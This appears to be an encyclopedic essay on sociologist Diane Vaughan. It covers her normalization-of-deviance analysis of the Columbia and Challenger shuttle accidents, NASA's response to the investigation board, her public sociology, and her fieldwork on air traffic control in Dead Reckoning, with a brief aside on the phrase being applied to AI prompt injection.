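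Another difference is a bigger problem for her theory, because she had concluded that the Challenger managers followed the rules and that conformity caused the disaster. In 2003 managers blocked the request for satellite pictures partly because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels, yet they themselves relied on an informal chain of command and on one influential person's opinion in place of hard data. Her account explains the gradual acceptance of foam well, but only partly explains the decisions made during the flight.

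The board's agreement with Vaughan is weak confirmation of her theory, because its chairman had championed her book since February, its report was outlined around the three parts of her theory, and she wrote one of the chapters. Some of the board's evidence is more independent. When Vaughan testified, she had seen no evidence that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia's foam strike, and she counted this as a difference from Challenger. An investigator in the field later found that schedule pressure had directly affected those decisions.

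The board also examined technical problems from the same years for which NASA halted launches until it had fixed them. These cases are useful for comparison because NASA responded differently. Tight budgets and deadlines cannot be the whole explanation, since NASA faced the same pressures when it grounded the shuttle over a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan argues that NASA stopped for obvious threats and normalized ambiguous ones. Her explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on how engineers decided which threats were obvious.

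Alexander Brown, a historian of technology, examines that engineering judgment more closely in the volume edited by Dick and Launius. Boeing's engineers used a computer model called Crater to predict the damage from foam, and he argues that they did not know its limits because computerization had hidden how it worked. In his view, accident investigators treated NASA's management, but not its engineering, as having a history and a culture. Vaughan explains why people trusted the analysis more fully than she explains why it was poor, so Brown's argument fills a gap in hers.

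In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, Boin and Schulman (2008) directly challenge the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's use of organization theory. In Chapter 7 of its report, the board had examined three organizations that manage high risk successfully and measured NASA against the "high-reliability organization", a term for bodies that run hazardous operations with very few serious failures. Boin and Schulman argue that the board misread the research on high-reliability organizations and that NASA's human spaceflight programs never were, and never could be, organizations of that kind. They would instead assess NASA as an organization that seeks reliability.

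Their criticism applies more to the standard used in Chapter 7 than to Vaughan's comparison in Chapter 8, and she would probably accept some of it. She has always described the shuttle as experimental and says that no reform can prevent every accident. But she maintains that these two accidents were preventable because the warnings had built up over years. It is harder to be sure of that when the shuttle returned from every flight with anomalies. NASA could not have stopped to investigate all of them thoroughly, and it is clear only in hindsight which two mattered.

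### NASA asks for advice

The morning after the report came out, the first question at O'Keefe's press conference was whether he had read Vaughan's book. He replied that everyone at NASA was reading it. An Associated Press reporter then called the associate administrator who had denied any similarity between the accidents, and the administrator admitted that he had been wrong. NASA promptly invited Vaughan to a dinner at its headquarters, where she spoke on September 3. She suspected that the press had a lot to do with the invitation.

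The officials she met were grieving and did not know how to carry out the board's recommendations, especially those on culture. NASA (2013) later published a similar complaint in its own magazine, that the board had blamed "culture" without making clear what the word meant or what the agency should change. Vaughan suggested that NASA pay sociologists and anthropologists to observe its daily work, and replace them every year before they absorbed its assumptions. At the end of the evening, two administrators asked her why it would not be enough to replace certain engineers with people of a different personality.

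She spoke again a few weeks later at a retreat in Maryland for forty of NASA's leaders. An administrator told them that headquarters was looking into what it would mean to "legally comply" with the recommendations rather than "fully comply". He later asked her to help make the changes. She refused, citing a conflict of interest, and privately feared that NASA wanted her only as a symbol. She also had no training in reorganizing an agency.

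Some people at the retreat had worked at NASA since Challenger and spoke of the second accident with tears in their eyes. In her fortieth-anniversary interview with Columbia Magazine, Vaughan recalls a woman who wept and said, "I can't believe we did this again." The magazine places this at a luncheon in Washington, but her 2006 article mentions only the dinner there, so the later version may combine two occasions.

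The manager of the International Space Station program liked the idea of resident observers, and in January 2004 Vaughan wrote a proposal for a study there. But headquarters had already advertised for a contractor to study the culture of the whole agency. It initially gave bidders three weeks to respond, over the Christmas holidays, and wanted data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan noted the irony that a demand to reduce schedule pressure had increased it. In February the station manager dropped her project, fearing trouble if its results conflicted with those of the larger study.

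That larger study appears to be *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA*, which used a survey by the firm BST. Vaughan objected that employees cannot report features of their culture they no longer notice, and that only 40 percent had initially responded. The second objection is weaker, because the assessment includes tests for response bias.

After the report, NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to recheck recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle program. This is close to a direct remedy for the normalization of deviance. However, NASA had started designing the center before it saw the full report, and the center was not the independent technical authority that the board wanted. Many insiders resisted creating that authority, and NASA was still working on it when Vaughan wrote "Changing NASA".

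NASA also planned to train managers to listen and engineers to speak up. Vaughan thought this left the schedule, the agency's goals and managers' power over engineers unchanged, while the White House had added the goal of human exploration beyond Earth orbit without enough money for it. NASA made its main changes in response to the board as a whole. It did not adopt the proposal most clearly her own, the resident observers.

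### Public sociology

Vaughan called her contribution to a 2004 symposium on public sociology "Public Sociologist by Accident". The sociologist Michael Burawoy uses the term "public sociology" for work that brings research to audiences outside the university, where it can affect public debate. He distinguishes it from professional sociology, which produces research and theory, critical sociology, which questions the assumptions behind them, and policy sociology, which serves a client's goal.

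In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan asks how a theory got from a 500-page academic book into an official report. She mainly credits analogy, because people who knew the facts of the Columbia accident recognized them in her account of Challenger. She adds that her university post and her book gave her standing as an expert, and that e-mail and television spread what she said. The eight-month investigation also gave her time to repeat her points and allowed casual contacts to become regular ones. Fellow sociologists supported her.

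Vaughan concedes that her experience was unusual. We cannot tell from a single success which of these conditions were necessary, and from her own account, an admiral's enthusiasm seems to have mattered at least as much. She partly acknowledges this when she notes that six of the board's first seven members were directors of safety, who were used to looking beyond technical causes.

Vaughan had always found media work stressful. She complains that journalists cut information down, that she often lost control of her ideas, and that television sometimes involved "outright manipulation and exploitation." Coverage in 2003 was much more accurate, which she attributes to the length of the investigation and the board's authority. Even so, phrases such as "missed signals" and "the normalization of deviance" reached the public more easily than her argument about budgets. Members of the House Committee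 on Science disliked that argument. One asked her whether criminal charges were appropriate, and another became angry when she explained how Congress had contributed to the accident.

The American Sociological Association gave her its award for the public understanding of sociology in 2006. She later appeared in documentaries by the BBC, the New York Times and PBS. The second edition of the Challenger book, published in 2016, added a preface on the legacy of both accidents. On January 28, 2021, the thirty-fifth anniversary of the Challenger accident, the Johnson Space Center streamed a discussion of the book between Vaughan and four NASA leaders, including the center's director.

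In the Columbia Magazine interview, Vaughan stressed that the engineers got no readings from the O-rings during flight. They could only predict what would happen, and they learned what had gone wrong after the shuttle returned.

### The phrase in other hands

Vaughan herself helped take the idea into firefighting and medicine. After her 1996 talk to the fire crews, she wrote an article for the magazine Wildfire, and the BBC interviewed her for programs on mistakes in surgery and failure in medicine. Other writers have applied her phrase to corporate wrongdoing. The University of Chicago Press blog post *The Normalization of Deviance* quotes the journalist Jerry Useem, who described the process in the Atlantic as a drift in which things classed as "not okay" slowly become "okay".

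Many people now use "normalization of deviance" for organizations that ignore their safety rules and get away with it. That is nearly the opposite of what Vaughan found at NASA, and it partly revives the explanation her book argued against, that managers broke the rules.

In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger, who applies the phrase "normalization of deviance" to companies that rely on the unpredictable and sometimes hostile output of AI models. Willison himself worried that nobody would care about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, until an attack did serious economic damage. Vaughan does not appear to have commented publicly on AI. Although one web page is headed "Diane Vaughan — On AI", it carries the names of Edo Segal and an AI model, Opus 4.6.

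## Air traffic control and the book Dead Reckoning

By the late 1990s Vaughan had written three books, each about things going wrong after people missed, misread or ignored early warnings. She now wanted to study a negative case, where things mostly went right, and to watch people at work, which she had been unable to do at NASA. She said in *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (Au, 2022) that air traffic control was the only suitable setting she could envision. The work involved technology and risk and was standardized enough for her to sit beside the controllers and follow what they did, and they mostly got it right.

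Vaughan started by asking "What makes this system so safe, or is it?" and what controllers do that technology cannot replace. She repeated both questions in Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022).

### Four facilities near Boston

In 1998 Vaughan was the only person who came for a tour of Boston Center, a large radar facility in New Hampshire. Her fieldwork began in March 2000 at four facilities that pass planes to one another. Boston Logan Tower handles takeoffs and landings at the city's main airport. Boston TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) handles planes at middle altitudes, and Boston Center handles them at high altitude. Bedford Tower is small but busy. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) explains that she chose these facilities because they represent the four kinds of work that controllers do.

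Vaughan plugged a headset into the controllers' positions and listened while they worked. In 2000, the headset, computers and keyboards all dated from the 1960s. At the smallest facility, controllers had taped together the foot pedals that connected their microphones. She also interviewed controllers and managers, surveyed a larger group, and searched archives for the system's history.

Vaughan had planned only an article or two. But controllers kept telling her about incidents from years before, and she saw how old decisions about equipment and work rules still affected the job. She left the facilities in June 2001 to write. Three months later, hijackers seized planes that three of her four facilities were handling, and in 2002 she went back. The shuttle Columbia accident interrupted her again in 2003. She returned again in the fall of 2017, after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),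 which runs the air traffic control system, had automated much of it.

By early 2018 the manuscript of Vaughan's *Dead Reckoning* was under review, and she told Stoltz she wanted her next study to be "something small, not a decade of work." The University of Chicago Press published the book in September 2021.

### System effects

The book's subtitle is *Air Traffic Control, System Effects, and Risk*. System effects occur when events and changes in one part of a large system alter the work done in other parts. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term as the title of a 1997 book, which Vaughan reviewed in 2000. The chart she showed the investigators in Houston traced effects from Washington down to NASA's engineers. In air traffic control, she also studied how the people at the bottom responded.

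The history begins with airport workers who signaled to pilots with flags. When the wind changed, they used a wheelbarrow to move their equipment to the other end of the runway. As planes flew higher and faster, the authorities marked out boundaries in the sky to keep them apart, and divided the work on the ground to match. The airlines and the military drove the development of airplanes, but the system on the ground depended on government money and lagged behind. In 1981 the controllers, who were short of staff and working overtime on flawed equipment, went on strike, and President Reagan fired the strikers.

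*The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), a long review on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, praises Vaughan for not treating "history" as a force in itself. In *Dead Reckoning*, she states that history affects the present only through many people and organizations, acting at different times and places for their own reasons. This is a good answer to Admiral Gehman, who had objected in 2003 that history sets the scene and causes nothing.

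### What controllers do

Dead reckoning is an old navigation method for working out a position without seeing it directly. Controllers do something similar when they predict where each plane will be and what their colleagues in other facilities are about to do with the planes they share.

Controllers first learn this at a training school in Oklahoma City, which some compared to boot camp. Men cried on the phone to their wives. Vaughan found that the training changed people physically. They learned to scan the edges of their vision, to take in a whole sequence of planes without fixing on one, and to follow other voices in the room while talking. With enough repetition, they could apply the basic rules "without thinking", which left their attention free for anything unusual.

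Trainees then work live traffic beside an experienced controller, who teaches them to recognize early signs of trouble. In one example, the trainer tells the trainee to listen to how a pilot answered, and predicts that the pilot won't be able to do what the trainee asked. The pilot's tone of voice is a weak signal, much like the first complaints in *Uncoupling*, but here the trainer teaches the trainee to take it seriously before anything has gone wrong.

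Vaughan uses the term "boundary work" for both moving planes across the invisible lines in the sky and getting a colleague on the other side to accept them, which the move requires. A controller who has no room answers "unable." The sender must then hold the plane, which crowds the sender's own airspace and soon backs up the next one. These disputes are a major source of stress, and controllers told Vaughan that the stress came from the people they worked with, not from the airplanes.

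Vaughan uses the term "ethnocognition" for what makes agreement possible between controllers. It consists of the system of knowledge they all share and a more detailed knowledge of their own location. A controller can coordinate with a stranger in another building because both have learned the same rules and habits.

When Vaughan asked controllers about a mistake and what they had learned from it, they recalled it in detail, often years later, including the planes, the people on shift and the moment they felt afraid. Yet they denied that the job was stressful, and one man who overheard her asking about it shouted, "Hey, Diane. Do I look stressed to you?" She found that they distanced themselves mentally from the danger. One controller at Logan Tower pretended that the planes below were his childhood train set. Others compared the fright of a close call to skiing down a slope.

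Some of this is uncomfortably similar to what Vaughan found at NASA. Controllers assured her that the work isn't risky if you follow all the rules, and the shuttle engineers had also drawn confidence from following theirs. She says that the controllers "normalized" their fear. But the engineers normalized physical evidence of damage rather than a feeling, and a controller who remembers a mistake in such detail has hardly explained it away. The interviews probably still understate the stress. One controller told her that the people who found the job stressful and risky had left long ago, so she could not have met them in the control rooms.

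### September 11, 2001

Two of the hijacked planes, American Airlines 11 and United 175, had taken off from Logan. Shepherd (2022), in *Dead Reckoning*, reported for an association of women controllers that the facilities Vaughan studied were working both flights. After the attacks, the FAA ordered all planes to land. More than 650 facilities cleared the sky of 4,395 planes in about two hours and fifteen minutes without an accident, which nobody had done before.

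Controllers normally work flows of traffic they know well. That morning they had to take planes they had never handled, bound for other places, and land them wherever there was room. For each diversion, they still had to follow the usual steps of giving the pilot a new heading and altitude, keeping the plane clear of others, and getting the next controller to accept it. The FAA's Command Center in Virginia and its regional offices coordinated the diversions across the country.

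One controller told Vaughan how they had managed it: "if we have to improvise, we improvise from the base." The base was "structure and routine." Controllers had also long been used to improvising, because the FAA issues the same rules and equipment to every facility, although no two airspaces are alike. When they got anything new, they habitually asked how to make it work locally. Some of their informal solutions worked so well that they became official procedure.

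The episode is strong evidence that the controllers could coordinate under pressure, but weaker evidence that they catch trouble early, since the hijackings were a kind of trouble their training had not prepared them for. Vaughan was not present that day and reconstructed it from the accounts of people who knew that every remaining plane had landed safely, and who may therefore have remembered more order than there was. However, she had watched the controllers work for more than a year before it happened, whereas she had made no comparable observations before the Challenger launch.

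### Automation and the new radar room

In the early 1990s the FAA began a modernization effort, NextGen, to move navigation from ground stations to satellites and automate much of the equipment. It also planned to merge small TRACONs into large ones, which would save the cost of upgrading decaying 1960s buildings. During the same years Congress cut the budget. Vaughan told Au that hiring stopped from 1992 through 2004, while the controllers who had joined in the 1980s were retiring.

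Her main example is the Boston Consolidated TRACON, where controllers from the Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, TRACONs moved into a shared new building in January 2004. Earlier mergers had combined facilities with similar traffic, so that all the controllers could learn to work each other's airspace. This merger was an experiment because Manchester's airspace was smaller and simpler than Boston's.

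Controllers were used to sitting elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms, where they could hear each other. The new control room was large, bright and high-ceilinged, and one controller compared the move to going "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar." The automated workstations were wider, so people sat further apart. Supervisors couldn't hear their controllers from the inner ring of desks where they sat, and couldn't reach them quickly because the ring had only three openings.

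Pay made matters worse. The FAA sets salaries by the complexity of a facility's traffic, so the Manchester controllers received Boston salaries on arrival, before they could work Boston's airspace. The Boston controllers easily learned Manchester's airspace, but the first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's failed, and some senior controllers retired early.

The controllers had some power to fix this because in the 1990s, after several public failures with new technology, the Clinton administration had given them a legal say in how the FAA designed and introduced changes. Managers, union representatives and controllers from both facilities formed a working group, whose members did not cooperate very well at first. The group split the inner ring into two smaller circles with four exits each. It also divided the airspace so that the two facilities shared some sectors and each kept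 others, and it matched pay to each controller's skill level. Manchester controllers could now stay with the old airspace or train for the harder one.

The senior controllers took much longer to build a common culture, which they did through daily teaching. The consolidated facility later became a model for other mergers of large and small TRACONs, which suggests the repair worked, though Vaughan gives no error counts from before and after it.

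Automation also affected the controllers' skills. Planes now flew standard routes with little handling by pilots or controllers, but occasionally one left its route, and the pilot and a new controller could not always cope. The FAA had shortened training to make up for a staff shortage, so new controllers had less of the ingrained skill needed in such cases. On one day described in the book, the wind shifted in a way the new equipment was not built to handle, so the controllers switched the equipment off and guided the planes in themselves.

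Vaughan concludes from this that technology will probably never replace controllers, because every airspace differs and someone has to interpret, negotiate and improvise. Her evidence shows convincingly that the equipment installed by 2017 still depended on controllers, most of all when it failed. Her claim about the future goes much further, and we can't predict from fieldwork that ended in 2017 what later equipment will be able to do. A machine may still be able to learn a skill that people cannot put into words.

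Her warning about staffing is better supported. Understanding Society also argues that each cut to control tower staff makes rare events such as midair collisions a little more likely. Observing control rooms can show how a shortage strains the work, but collisions are too rare for it to show how much the risk rises.

### NASA and air traffic control compared

In her 2024 article, Vaughan compares NASA with the air traffic control system. Both are government monopolies that move people through space under deadlines, and Congress underfunded both. Yet NASA lost two shuttles, while the air traffic system remained safe. Lack of money therefore cannot by itself explain the disasters.

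Vaughan attributes the difference between air traffic control and NASA mainly to organization. Air traffic control is formally a hierarchy, but in practice it is what the sociologist David Stark calls a heterarchy, in which people at every level argue openly and work things out together. Controllers all do the same job and belong to a union, which NASA's engineers did not have. When risk increased, controllers could change the arrangements they worked under. At NASA, engineers' objections on the eve of the Challenger launch did not stop it, and in 2003 managers left engineers out of the decision about satellite pictures.

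She now gives rank more weight than she did in her 1996 book, writing of "dis-empowered engineers" and suggesting that a more democratic discussion before the Challenger launch might have ended differently. This brings her closer to Meiksins, who had pointed to the hierarchy between NASA and its contractor.

The comparison is inherently limited because, as Vaughan herself points out, the shuttle was experimental while airliners are a standard technology. A controller handles many ordinary flights in a single shift and learns within minutes whether a judgment was sound. The booster engineers had a couple of dozen flights to learn from and could inspect the joints only afterward. A union and a habit of open argument would not have given them the controllers' experience. NASA's reviews were also meant to provoke disagreement. Vaughan argues that they failed because engineers fixed each problem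 a reviewer found before going up to the next level, so the original judgment kept gaining support. Her explanation is persuasive, and it suggests that how an objection is handled matters more than whether anyone is free to raise it.

### Reviews and honors

Reviewers admired the book. In *Keeping Us Safe in the Sky*, Hallett (2023) counted it among the publications that come along "every 25 years or so" and show how research should be done. He had a reservation about a boundary that Vaughan had helped to draw, which he attributed to her earlier work on Challenger and not to any agenda. The American Journal of Sociology review, as excerpted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the book, was cooler. It credited *Dead Reckoning* with "valuable texture and tantalizing clues" rather than an explanation of why American commercial passenger flights had seen two deaths since 2010.

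Vaughan studied four facilities in one region, which is a narrow base for claims about a national system. She argues that they are "a microcosm of the larger system" because they cover every kind of controlling and exchange planes with one another. The shared training and rules support her argument, as does September 11, when hundreds of facilities she had never visited performed as the four she studied did. But she also insists that no two facilities are alike, and quotes a controller who said that in a new place "you have to become a different person." She describes the old Boston TRACON's sense of collective responsibility as unique. Her account of how controllers think probably holds across the country, but her account of how they repaired the merged facility may depend a good deal on conditions specific to Boston.

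The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics gave the book its 2023 Gardner-Lasser award, which is for works of aerospace history from the previous five years. The American Sociological Association's section on communication, information technology and media gave it an honorable mention the same year. Vaughan presented her findings to controllers in April 2022, as keynote speaker at the annual meeting of Professional Women Controllers in Charlotte.

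### The book on theorizing

Vaughan's next book is to be *Theorizing: Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization*, which shares its main title with her 2014 chapter. She was still writing it when the comparison with NASA appeared in March 2024. It will explain analogical theorizing through her own comparisons and those of other scholars.

She told Au that people learn by analogy from childhood, as when a child who has touched something hot recognizes the next hot thing. In her view, even a citation marks a similarity to or difference from another work. She hopes to show when the method works and when it does not, so that others can teach it. Explaining when it fails would be especially useful, since she has published more about comparisons that succeeded.
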